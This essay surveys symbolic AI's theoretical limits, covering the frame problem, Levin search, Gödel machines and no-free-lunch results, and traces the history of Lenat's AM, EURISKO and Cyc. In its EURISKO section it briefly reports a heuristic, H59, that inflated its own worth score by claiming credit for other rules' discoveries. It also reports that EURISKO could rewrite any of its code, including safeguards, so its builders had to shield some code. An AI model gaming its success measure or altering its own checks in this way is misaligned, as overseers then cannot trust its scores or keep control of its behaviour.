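In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes identified another difficulty, which they named the frame problem. A program can deduce from their axiom about the safe that the safe is open after the person uses the key, but not that the person still has the key or that the other safe in the room is still shut. Somebody has to add an axiom for each fact that an action does not change. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, there could be nearly 100,000 of these axioms, almost all too obvious for a person to think of.

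The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. An axiom saying that a person at the safe with the right key can open it fails if the lock has frozen, the key snaps or someone has welded the door shut. The builder can add each of these conditions to the axiom, but there are always more.

Non-monotonic logics address both problems with defaults: facts stay as they are unless something changes them, and an action works unless something prevents it. These two sentences replace a very long list. But defaults can conflict, as in McDermott's puzzle, where someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred stays alive, but they cannot both be true. The simplest logics of this sort give no reason to prefer the sensible outcome, in which Fred dies, to one in which the gun becomes unloaded for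 no reason and he survives.

Levesque and Brachman noted that, according to the best formal accounts of the time, reasoning with defaults was harder than reasoning without them. To conclude by default that Tweety, a bird, flies, a program must show that nothing it knows implies the contrary. In full first-order logic, no general method can do this. Defaults therefore leave the builders less to write but the program more to work out. Both affect whether a general design is practical, but no theorem gives the total effort required.

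### Why a general design exists if any program is one

Programs can be translated into first-order logic, which makes the logic undecidable but also gives builders their best answer to the charge that the general design is absent. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) shows how to describe a computer in axioms. For example, one axiom is that if the computer is at instruction n and no jump is due, it will be at instruction n + 1 at the next moment. With enough axioms like this and a program's code, one can deduce every later state of the computer. So if any computer program is generally intelligent, its code and the axioms form a knowledge base in first-order logic, and a theorem prover that derives the program's outputs will behave as the program does, only more slowly.

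The argument assumes that such a program is possible. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is beyond computation, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. The lack of an accepted proof against the assumption does not show that it is true.

Even if it is true, the builders gain less than they might hope. The knowledge base in the argument describes instructions and memory cells. If the intelligent program were a neural network, the axioms would contain its parameters and the rules of arithmetic, but nothing a reader would recognise as knowledge about birds. The logicists wanted sentences about the world that people could write and understand, and it remains open whether any such knowledge base is enough for general intelligence.

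The argument from universal computation also fails for the restricted languages. If a language could describe every computation, a program that answered every question in it in finite time could decide which programs stop, and no program can do that. Builders who want guaranteed answers therefore have to use a language that can't describe every computation, so the argument doesn't apply to their program unless they write the rest of it in a language that can.

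It also doesn't help with the search, just as knowing that every good novel is a string of letters doesn't help a novelist decide what to write.

### The price of searching without getting stuck

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that doesn't get stuck at local optima, as local search can. It requires a quick way to check a proposed solution. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method, which runs every possible program in parallel and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, so each additional bit halves a program's share. The search stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes at most about 2^l × t steps.

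Levin search never uses a score for partial success, so a deceptive objective cannot mislead it. It would find the 90-point design in the five-choice example. If builders have a quick check, then, no design is strictly out of reach. The remaining question is the price. Suppose the program that solves the problem needs only a millionth of a second:

| Length of the program | Factor | Time at most |
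| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | 3 × 10^287 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, or about twenty words. Turing estimated 10^9 bits for a program that plays the imitation game, and for a program of that length the factor has about 300 million digits.

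These search times assume a searcher who knows nothing about the problem. Hutter mentions that researchers have applied Levin search successfully "when handled with care", and a person who knows which programs are plausible can do far better. But general intelligence also lacks the quick check that Levin search needs, because nobody can write tests for unforeseen tasks.

Hutter's own algorithm gets rid of the enormous factor, for problems with an exact formal specification. It searches through proofs, which is feasible in principle because, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, a program can list all the proofs in a formal system. One process, with 10 per cent of the computing time, looks for proofs that some program p meets the specification and finishes within a time bound t. Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates these bounds for the input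 at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound. Hutter proved that for any such p and any input x,

time(x) ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. So if someone discovers a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and proves that it works, Hutter's algorithm already matches it on large enough tables to within a factor of about five.

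The constant c includes the time needed to find the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^302 steps, not counting the time to check each candidate proof. He calls his bounds "tremendous" and says that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all". Nobody has a formal specification of general intelligence, so builders cannot apply the algorithm to it.

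Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. When the searcher proves that a particular rewrite will give higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and resources, and that the machine never stops at a local peak. In the five-choice example, the machine could go straight from two correct settings to five if it could prove that five score 90.

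Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he argues that humans could not do much without a proof either. But engineers constantly adopt changes because tests went well, and a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces proof with testing. A more practical difficulty is that the machine needs axioms about stories and the people in them to prove that a rewrite will make a program better at understanding stories. Someone has to write those axioms, and the builders of symbolic systems got stuck on that task.

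### No method is best on every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems limit every method of search and learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) states that "without making strong assumptions, a single algorithm cannot simultaneously solve all problems well."

A small case illustrates the proof. Suppose there are four designs, each of which works or fails, and all 16 patterns of success and failure are equally likely. A builder tests two of them. Whatever the results, four patterns remain possible, and each untested design works in exactly two of them. Choosing a design similar to the successful ones therefore does no better, on average, than choosing at random or choosing one similar to the failures.

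Evolution and deep learning have both produced remarkable results, even though the argument that tuning heuristics cannot be expected to lead anywhere applies equally to them. Something must therefore be wrong with the argument's assumption that all patterns are equally likely. The 2023 paper explains the mistake using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Fewer than one string in a thousand comes from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. An average over all possible problems is thus almost entirely an average over noise. The paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks suit this structure well. Whether hand-written logic suits it as well is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

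### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Many symbolic researchers hoped for a short, elegant theory of reasoning. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a result that counts against one version of this hope. The result concerns programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it has unlimited time and data to do so.

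For every predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can produce this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and outputting the opposite of the digit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can produce must itself contain about n bits or more. Otherwise, the sequence it always gets wrong would be among those it learns, which is a contradiction.

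Legg then showed that mathematicians cannot find the most powerful predictors by proof. Suppose a formal system contained a proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could list all proofs until it reached that one, and then output the predictor. This program would be a description of the predictor, and it would need only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. For large n, that is shorter than the roughly n bits the earlier result requires, so there is no such proof. Legg estimates that the limit is at an n of around 1,000. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

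This supports the build-and-patch cycle over deriving a general design from first principles, and it applies to neural networks as much as to logic. But another of Legg's results limits its reach. A single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore so slow to compute that they are unlikely to matter in practice. The simple predictor is also impractical, since after 50 digits it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one.

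### A claim that general AI is mathematically impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went much further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Rapaport (2024) in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They say such a model is mathematically impossible for complex systems, including the brain. They therefore compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine.

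Rapaport replies that they have confused two senses of "cannot". Their evidence supports what he calls the Epistemic Cannot, that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling such systems, but their conclusion needs the Logical Cannot, that no such method can exist. They cite the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop as an example of the impossibility they mean, but offer no comparable proof. For the claim that mathematics will not advance far enough, they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

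He also denies that AI must emulate the brain. A program could get the same results by a different process, and it would only have to perform within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical argument when they claim that any approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially far from reality. But people also act on rough models of a complex world, and they can look again when their expectations fail.

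Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse on most subjects, with mistakes, so that claim is plausible only if "appropriately" means "perfectly". If their argument worked, it would rule out every kind of general AI, so it gives no reason to doubt hand-written logic more than learning.

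### Hard problems and ordinary ones

A problem that is hard in general can be easy in most of the cases that arise in practice. Thirty either-or facts produce about a billion cases if all 30 are relevant to the question, but only eight cases if three are relevant. Levesque and Brachman acknowledged that a theorem prover may work well on a wide range of questions, although some short questions will always take it a very long time to answer. By 1985, theorem provers had helped settle open questions in mathematics.

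How much the bad cases matter depends on how long the user can wait. A mathematician can let a program run for months and redirect it if it makes no progress. Levesque and Brachman contrasted this with a robot that has to find out whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, before it can act. They thought it irresponsible to offer a general reasoning service that would probably work most of the time, because nobody could describe an average question. Doyle and Patil objected that, whatever speed a system guarantees, some tasks will need a faster answer. They wanted to judge a system by how useful its answers are to the user as well as how long they take.

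To predict from theory how a general program would perform, a mathematician would need a description of the problems it will encounter, including ones nobody has seen yet. Without that description, builders have to run programs on real questions to learn how often hard cases arise.

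## AM and EURISKO, programs that looked for their own concepts and rules

The builders of a symbolic program would not have to write all its concepts and heuristics by hand if it could add useful ones itself. Douglas Lenat built two programs to try this. AM, his doctoral project at Stanford, looked for new concepts in elementary mathematics, and its successor, EURISKO, also looked for new heuristics.

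### How AM chose what to do

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most of the slots were empty, and AM worked by filling them in. When this produced something that its rules rated as very interesting, AM created a record for a new concept, with more empty slots to fill.

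About 250 heuristics guided AM. One was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as "fill in examples of set equality", and gave a reason for each. AM kept the tasks on a list called the agenda and gave each one a priority based on its reasons, so a task could move up when another heuristic proposed it for a new reason. AM took the top task, applied the relevant heuristics, added any new tasks they proposed, and repeated the process.

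Lenat compared AM's search to hill-climbing, another name for local search, because AM explored whatever looked most promising at each point. It had no final target, so a run could neither succeed nor fail. In a search for a proof, the rules of logic determine which steps are legal, and heuristics narrow them down. AM had no list of legal steps and considered only the steps that its heuristics proposed. Removing a heuristic therefore made its search smaller, and AM could not reach a concept unless some chain of heuristics led to it.

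AM made many of its new concepts by editing code. Each definition was a short program in Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy designed, and the program returned true or false for any object. The definition of "set of sets" was, in simplified form,

(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))

which is true if s is a set and every member of s is a set. To generalise it, AM could replace "Set" with "List" and get a test for lists of lists. It then created a concept with that definition, and only later looked for examples and patterns that might show whether the concept was any use.

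### From equality to prime numbers

AM's route to prime numbers began with equality. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, so the heuristic about tests that most things fail led it to loosen the definition of equality. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition on the first items, the test is true whenever the two lists run out together, that is, when they have the same length.

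An operation called CANONIZE then searched for a way to make any two lists of the same length equal, and found that it could replace every item with the same symbol, T. "Cat, dog" and "red, blue" both become "T, T". Kenneth Haase of MIT, who later rebuilt part of the program, writes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM called these objects "Bags-of-Ts" and that Lenat renamed them "Numbers". Arithmetic followed quickly, with the union of "T, T" and "T, T, T" giving "T, T, T, T, T", or 2 + 3 = 5.

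That sum works only because the collections are bags, in which an item can occur more than once. In a set, the five Ts would count as one. Lenat had included bags among the starting concepts. He wrote in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the second program, that AM's discovery of arithmetic therefore had little significance.

AM reached multiplication in four ways. In one, it replaced each T in one bag with a copy of another bag, so that "T, T, T" and "T, T" gave three pairs, or six Ts. The others were repeated addition, pairing every member of one set with every member of another, and counting the subsets of a set. When the four operations turned out to be equivalent, AM gave multiplication a high worth.

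Another heuristic is to study the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication splits a number into factors, so 12 gives 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3, among others. A further heuristic is to single out the things for which an operation gives an extreme result. Leaving 1 aside, the numbers with the fewest factors are the primes. AM also singled out the numbers with the most factors, which led Lenat to some mathematics that was new to him. After defining primes, AM generated the conjectures that every number has only one factorisation into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

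Lenat reported that AM made these discoveries by itself, with a person watching. But he had chosen the starting concepts, and he used primes to illustrate his method of collecting heuristics, which was to work backwards from known discoveries. A critic could suspect that the heuristics already encoded elementary number theory. The best evidence against this is an experiment in which Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry. AM was almost as productive there, and defined parallel lines and similar and congruent triangles.

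### Why AM stopped

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It defined square roots for whole numbers but never came close to defining fractions. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties of it, and dropped it. It never had a usable concept of remainder, greatest common divisor, or "greater than".

Lenat explained AM's limits in 1976 by arguing that heuristics are mostly "compiled hindsight". AM's rules included what people had learned from experience about which questions about sets were worth asking. The rules had no similar lessons about the concepts AM created, and AM had difficulty forming those lessons itself.

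Other researchers found it hard to judge how much AM had done. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a wider problem, that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was not always clear. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Even the step to prime numbers has two explanations. Lenat's thesis attributes it to the heuristic about extreme results, while Haase attributes it to a rule for overlapping classes, which applied because some factorisations, but not most, consist of exactly two numbers. Both rules may have played a part, but a reader can't tell from the descriptions.

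The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain it. Haase's reconstruction comes closest to such a study. His earlier memo, also called *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986), reported that his prototype duplicated about half of AM's published performance, so the method does work to some extent for someone other than Lenat. The prototype may have missed the other half because it was unfinished or because Lenat never published some of the details.

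### Why edits to Lisp code worked for mathematics

Lenat tried to fix this by having AM explore heuristics too. Each heuristic would be a record like any other, and the existing heuristics would modify it and test the result. He began this work in 1976 and expected it to be straightforward, but the new heuristics were almost always useless and often harmful.

Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* traces the difficulty to representation. Lenat argued that AM had really been exploring the space of short Lisp programs. Lisp has its roots in mathematical logic, so common mathematical ideas are short in it, and a small edit to the code for one idea often gives the code for another. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built concepts on top of concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits stopped producing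 anything useful.

The heuristics were like that from the start. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. Suppose a short definition contains 10 symbols and a program can replace each with any of 20 others. There are 200 possible single-symbol edits, and the program can try them all. A rule with 60 lines of 10 symbols each has 12,000 such edits, and most of them damage the rule because its other lines depend on the one that changed.

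The same editing operations and the same kind of search worked on the short definitions but failed on the long rules. In the objection's terms, the two cases differ in what lies near a working design. Lisp can express any program, so the design space contained every useful heuristic Lenat wanted, but almost none was a small edit away from a heuristic AM had.

### Shorter rules in EURISKO

Lenat therefore changed the notation. He looked through the IF and THEN parts for code that recurred and gave each kind its own slot. Many rules printed a message as their last step, for example, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the messages there. Over six years, dozens of such slots replaced IF and THEN, and the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. A program that edits the ThenFinallyPrint slot can only change what a rule prints, so a bad edit does limited damage.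 After the change, a high proportion of edits produced sensible rules again.

EURISKO learned from a mistake it made with a heuristic called H12. H12 had often succeeded, so another rule led EURISKO to generalise it by replacing AND with OR in the quick test for whether it was relevant. The new rule passed that test much more often but was relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the error, such as "never replace AND by OR in an IF slot". Most of these would be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. Two survived, one in a modified form.

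The redesign didn't remove AM's limit in mathematics. EURISKO began with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in 500 hours. It rated 200 of those as interesting, and people who looked at them agreed. They included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was that if a program needs the inverse of a function even once, it's usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. That is good advice about computation in general, but EURISKO found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind that AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields thoroughly, or that he had organised the knowledge too rigidly.

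### Two tournaments and a circuit

EURISKO's most famous result came from *Traveller*, a science-fiction game whose tournament gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules covering costs and trade-offs ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 records for the game by hand, each about half a page long, and gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then changed the designs, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for further changes.

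With about 50 parameters per ship and 10 values for each, a single ship has about 10^50 possible designs. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time, and a battle took at least two minutes, so it could have simulated at most 39,000 battles. It could still make progress because many of the choices helped on their own. A fleet did better with more ships, more armour or smaller ships.

EURISKO discovered some of its designs by accident. In one battle, a side lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that nothing could hit it. EURISKO made such a boat a standard part of the fleet, and then found a slow ship with one huge, easily aimed weapon that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat.

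The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most other players brought about 20 large ships, and a computer model built by the game's designers had also favoured about 20. In a typical battle the enemy sank 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange and lost 5, which left 81 ships against 15. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and unarmoured. EURISKO had reused a general rule from the first year, that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

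These fleets faced opponents whom Lenat did not choose, so their wins are better evidence than a program's own ratings. But they are evidence of skill at exploiting one set of rules. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat agreed that little of this would apply to a real navy.

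Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The 60/40 split is his impression, since he had no run without his intervention to compare it with.

In circuit design, the notation affected what EURISKO found. The program looked for devices for three-dimensional microchips, at first in a language for placing materials next to each other and applying electric fields. It quickly rediscovered the diode and the MOSFET, a standard kind of transistor, which Lenat attributed to their being "short sentences" in that language. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor advising the project, decided that this level was too low, and the team switched to a language that described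 the paths along which current flows. A systematic search in the new language found a compact memory circuit by luck. When the team went back to heuristics, rules about symmetry almost immediately produced a small device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once.

The program also improved its own notation here. The slot for a device's parts filled up with dozens or hundreds of entries, and a heuristic about overloaded slots led EURISKO to replace it with separate slots for gates, wires and different regions of material. Lenat thought this ability to invent slots was among the program's most important, although EURISKO used it rarely, making on average one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics.

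### Why EURISKO needed a supervisor

Lenat's 1983 paper treats EURISKO as work in progress and has no post-mortem like the one he gave AM, but it describes several problems that would have stopped the program if people had not stepped in. Lenat soon turned to entering common-sense knowledge by hand in the Cyc project.

EURISKO scored its rules by their worth, but the score was a deceptive objective, since a rule could raise it without discovering anything. H59, a heuristic that EURISKO had written, reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat's team found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules produced a valuable conjecture. EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard, so the team had to put some of the code where the program could not alter it. On another occasion, EURISKO wrote a rule that all machine-written rules were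 terrible and should be deleted, and that rule was one of the first it deleted.

Lenat had also written EURISKO's control code as records so that the program could improve it, but its changes always introduced bugs. He compared a large program to a structure of thousands of pieces in unstable balance, where a random change is far more likely to break something than to improve it. EURISKO succeeded in modifying Lisp functions only when someone had already divided them into small, labelled slots. It made one real improvement this way by speeding up a standard equality test, which exposed a bug in that version of Lisp.

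Each new subject also took a good deal of work by hand. The game needed its 146 records, and the programming part of EURISKO needed 200. Some knowledge carried over between subjects. Lenat added general strategies based on chess and bridge, such as the feint and the trap, and EURISKO worked out versions of them for Go, even though the person who wrote the strategies did not know the rules of Go. EURISKO never played Go very well. Lenat reported on only eight subjects, too few to show whether the work per subject would fall as the program grew.

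Finally, EURISKO needed a quick way to test its ideas. Lenat made this one of his conditions for a suitable subject, along with a large, little-explored space rich in useful rules of thumb. In the circuit work, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and he thought one in a billion would have been hopeless at the time. A simulator can supply the tests, but it also limits what the program can discover. Lenat's example was a program with a simulator of Newtonian physics, which might rediscover Newton's laws but could never reach Einstein's. There is no simulator for general intelligence. Lenat admitted that his conditions came from the same cases he used them to explain, so they could be tested only on new subjects.

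### A heuristic that worked only once

Haase thought that Lenat and Brown's account was incomplete. By his count, AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting concepts, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was only five edits away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was impressed instead that AM had defined numbers along the way, which gave it the vocabulary to pick out primes as interesting.

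Haase described discovery as a cycle in which a program uses its concepts to make new ones, then uses the new ones in the same way. The cycle is powerful because the possibilities multiply. With 115 concepts and one operation that joins any two of them, there are 13,225 combinations. Joining those in pairs gives about 175 million, and another round gives 3 × 10^16. A program needs heuristics to search so many combinations, and its new concepts must be in a form the heuristics can use.

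CANONIZE failed on that last requirement. In principle, it should work on any two tests where one is a looser version of the other. "Leaves the same remainder when divided by 5" is a looser version of "equals", so CANONIZE could have sorted the numbers into five classes and led to a new kind of arithmetic. But Lenat's code recognised only a few differences between lists, such as different items or a different order. Numbers were rows of identical Ts, which can't differ in either of those ways, so CANONIZE worked once, to create the numbers, but could do nothing further with them.

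Haase's diagnosis is more specific than Lenat's, and it suggests a repair. His program, Cyrano, was meant to store the classes themselves as full concepts, so that it could apply the same operation to them again. He hoped it would reach fractions, which are classes of pairs such as 1/2 and 2/4. In 1987 Cyrano had not advanced far enough to test this, and Haase did not yet know how it should choose among the many abstractions it could form.

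People supplied most of the notations that made discoveries reachable. McCarthy designed Lisp, Lenat provided bags and divided up the heuristics, and Gibbons moved the circuit work to a better level. Each program stalled even though its language could in principle express what it was missing, which supports the objection's demand for evidence that a general design is reachable. A defender of symbolic AI can reply that Lenat found the fault and repaired it, and that EURISKO then invented a few notations of its own. This is fair, but the repair took six years. Moving from one notation to the next is also a search, and neither program could continue it for long without help.

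### The recovered source code

For forty years, few people could check any of this. Lenat had kept EURISKO's code private, and later in life he said he had no copy of either program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) reports that the code was in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame, a programmer, found it in November 2023 by searching for file names from the last pages of Lenat's thesis, where Lenat invites readers to "steal AM" and names the files they would need. Lenat's files in the archive had been password-protected until his death that year. They included AM, EURISKO and material on the *Traveller* fleets.

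The code is dense and has few comments, but another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs in Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used. According to White_Flame, the code needed almost no changes.

A running program makes the missing experiments possible, though it doesn't by itself explain how EURISKO worked. Someone could let EURISKO run for weeks without the morning weeding and count how many of its new heuristics are any good. They could also put the code for its heuristics back into long IF and THEN parts, change nothing else, and measure how much the proportion of useful edits falls. If it barely changed, that would be evidence against Lenat and Brown's explanation.

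## Cyc, forty years of common sense entered by hand

Lenat came to think AM and EURISKO had stopped discovering things because they began with too little knowledge. In 1984, he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He planned to have his staff write down common sense by hand until the program contained enough to learn the rest by reading. He knew the odds were poor. *Doug Lenat*, a profile of him, opens with his advice to take any "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". He worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, and the project is the longest test of the build-and-patch method.

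### Why more knowledge should have been enough

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) made the case for Cyc in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped create expert systems, and the paper's knowledge principle generalises from them, emphasising task-specific knowledge.

Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut the list to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance then left a single structure, with nothing more to search. This last step shortened the list by a factor of more than a million, compared with a factor of 40 for the previous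 three combined.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program needs only 50 to 1,000 rules to perform many useful tasks competently, and that experts can supply most of them by correcting the program's mistakes. But expert systems were brittle. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A factory scheduling program could not infer that a milling machine with a hole drilled through its base plate was still good for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through.

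According to Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis, people cope with unexpected situations by falling back on more general knowledge or by drawing analogies with distant subjects. Joining many expert systems together would not give a program this ability, because the builders of each had simplified time, space and belief in their own way. Somebody had to write down the general knowledge that all the systems lacked. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that the evidence for this hypothesis was weaker than the evidence for the knowledge principle.

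They also claimed that intelligence does not require any sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. In their view, programmers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and rules for choosing among them were just more knowledge. The plan depends on this claim, because if it is false, people could complete the knowledge base and still not have a generally intelligent program.

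The paper's conclusion is titled "Beyond Local Maxima". Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded programs without much knowledge as one local maximum and expert systems as another, and they criticised researchers for building narrow systems in six months when the field needed a decade of work on breadth. They therefore accepted much of the objection's account of how builders get stuck. Their remedy was to keep building a broad knowledge base through the years when it would be less useful than a narrow one. This would work only if adding common sense led to something better, and they proposed to test that by building the knowledge base.

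### The point at which reading would take over

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected people to enter knowledge at a roughly constant rate, while a program would read faster the more knowledge it already contained. At some size, it would gain knowledge faster by reading than people could add by hand. Once it had absorbed what humanity knew, it would have to learn by doing its own research.

The time this takes depends heavily on how much a program gains from reading, which nobody had measured in 1987. Suppose the staff enter 100,000 statements a year, and a year's reading adds one statement for every ten in the knowledge base. Reading overtakes typing at a million statements, after a little over seven years. If reading adds only one statement for every thousand, it overtakes typing at 100 million, after nearly 700 years. If a larger knowledge base does not improve reading at all, reading may never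 overtake typing.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that Cyc would need under a million frames, which are records for concepts like those in AM. They expected the work to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. Several rough calculations had come out near a million. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because they count concepts, and a program also needs facts about how the concepts are related.

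They thought 20 to 50 per cent of the million might be enough. If useful analogies were spread evenly over all concepts, a program with 30 per cent of the concepts would recognise about 30 per cent of the analogies people drew. They said they had no data on whether analogies were spread evenly.

*Cyc*, Liu's (2025) critical history of the project, describes an earlier forecast that bears more directly on the objection. In 1985 Lenat's team needed dozens of new frames to encode each encyclopedia article, but they expected to need only about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. Had that happened, it would have been strong evidence that each new subject takes less hand-work as a knowledge base grows.

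### Contexts and defaults

Cyc's staff write in a language called CycL. The statement `(isa Socrates Human)` puts Socrates in the collection of humans, and `(genls Human Animal)` makes every human an animal. In a simplified form, the rule that humans are mortal is:

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))`

Here `?X` is a variable that can stand for anything. A statement of this kind in the knowledge base is an assertion.

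CycL began as records with slots, like the notation of AM and EURISKO. This format was awkward for expressing relations among three things, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and beliefs about other people's wishes. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that the team therefore moved to first-order logic with some extensions. This was a large design change, and the staff had to re-enter much of their work.

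Some choices of notation in Cyc saved work later. Cyc represents an act of giving as an object with a giver, a receiver and a gift, so people can add a date or a place without changing anything else. If a programmer instead recorded that John gave Mary a book as a relation between John, Mary and the book, someone would have to change the relation to add that it happened last August, and change it again to add that it happened in a library.

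Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Lenat's team at first gave each assertion a number for its certainty. They dropped the numbers because dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fourth decimal place could decide which rule took precedence. Cyc now compares the arguments for and against a conclusion, aided by assertions that one statement is more likely than another.

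Each assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's builders call a microtheory. In a microtheory that assumes enough light, people can see noses, while in one about total darkness they can see nothing. These do not contradict each other, because when Cyc carries an assertion from one context to another, it also carries the assumptions that the contexts do not share. This partly answers Hewitt's complaint about logic, since the knowledge base as a whole need not be consistent.

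Microtheories also let Lenat's team write several partial models of time, space and causality that together covered common cases, instead of looking for one correct theory of each. But someone has to decide which microtheory each new assertion belongs in, and Liu reports that Cyc had more than 20,000 of them by 2010.

### One query and a thousand reasoning modules

Suppose a user asks which places are political subdivisions of Canada. In CycL the query is:

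`(geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?WHAT)`

Cyc first creates a temporary microtheory for the session, then looks for values of `?WHAT` that make the statement true. If nobody has entered the answer directly, Cyc can use the rule that every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada. It then searches for Canadian provinces and finds the stored assertion `(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)`. It returns Manitoba as a value of `?WHAT` and finds Ontario, Quebec and the other provinces the same way. The user can inspect the rules and facts behind each answer and the microtheories they came from.

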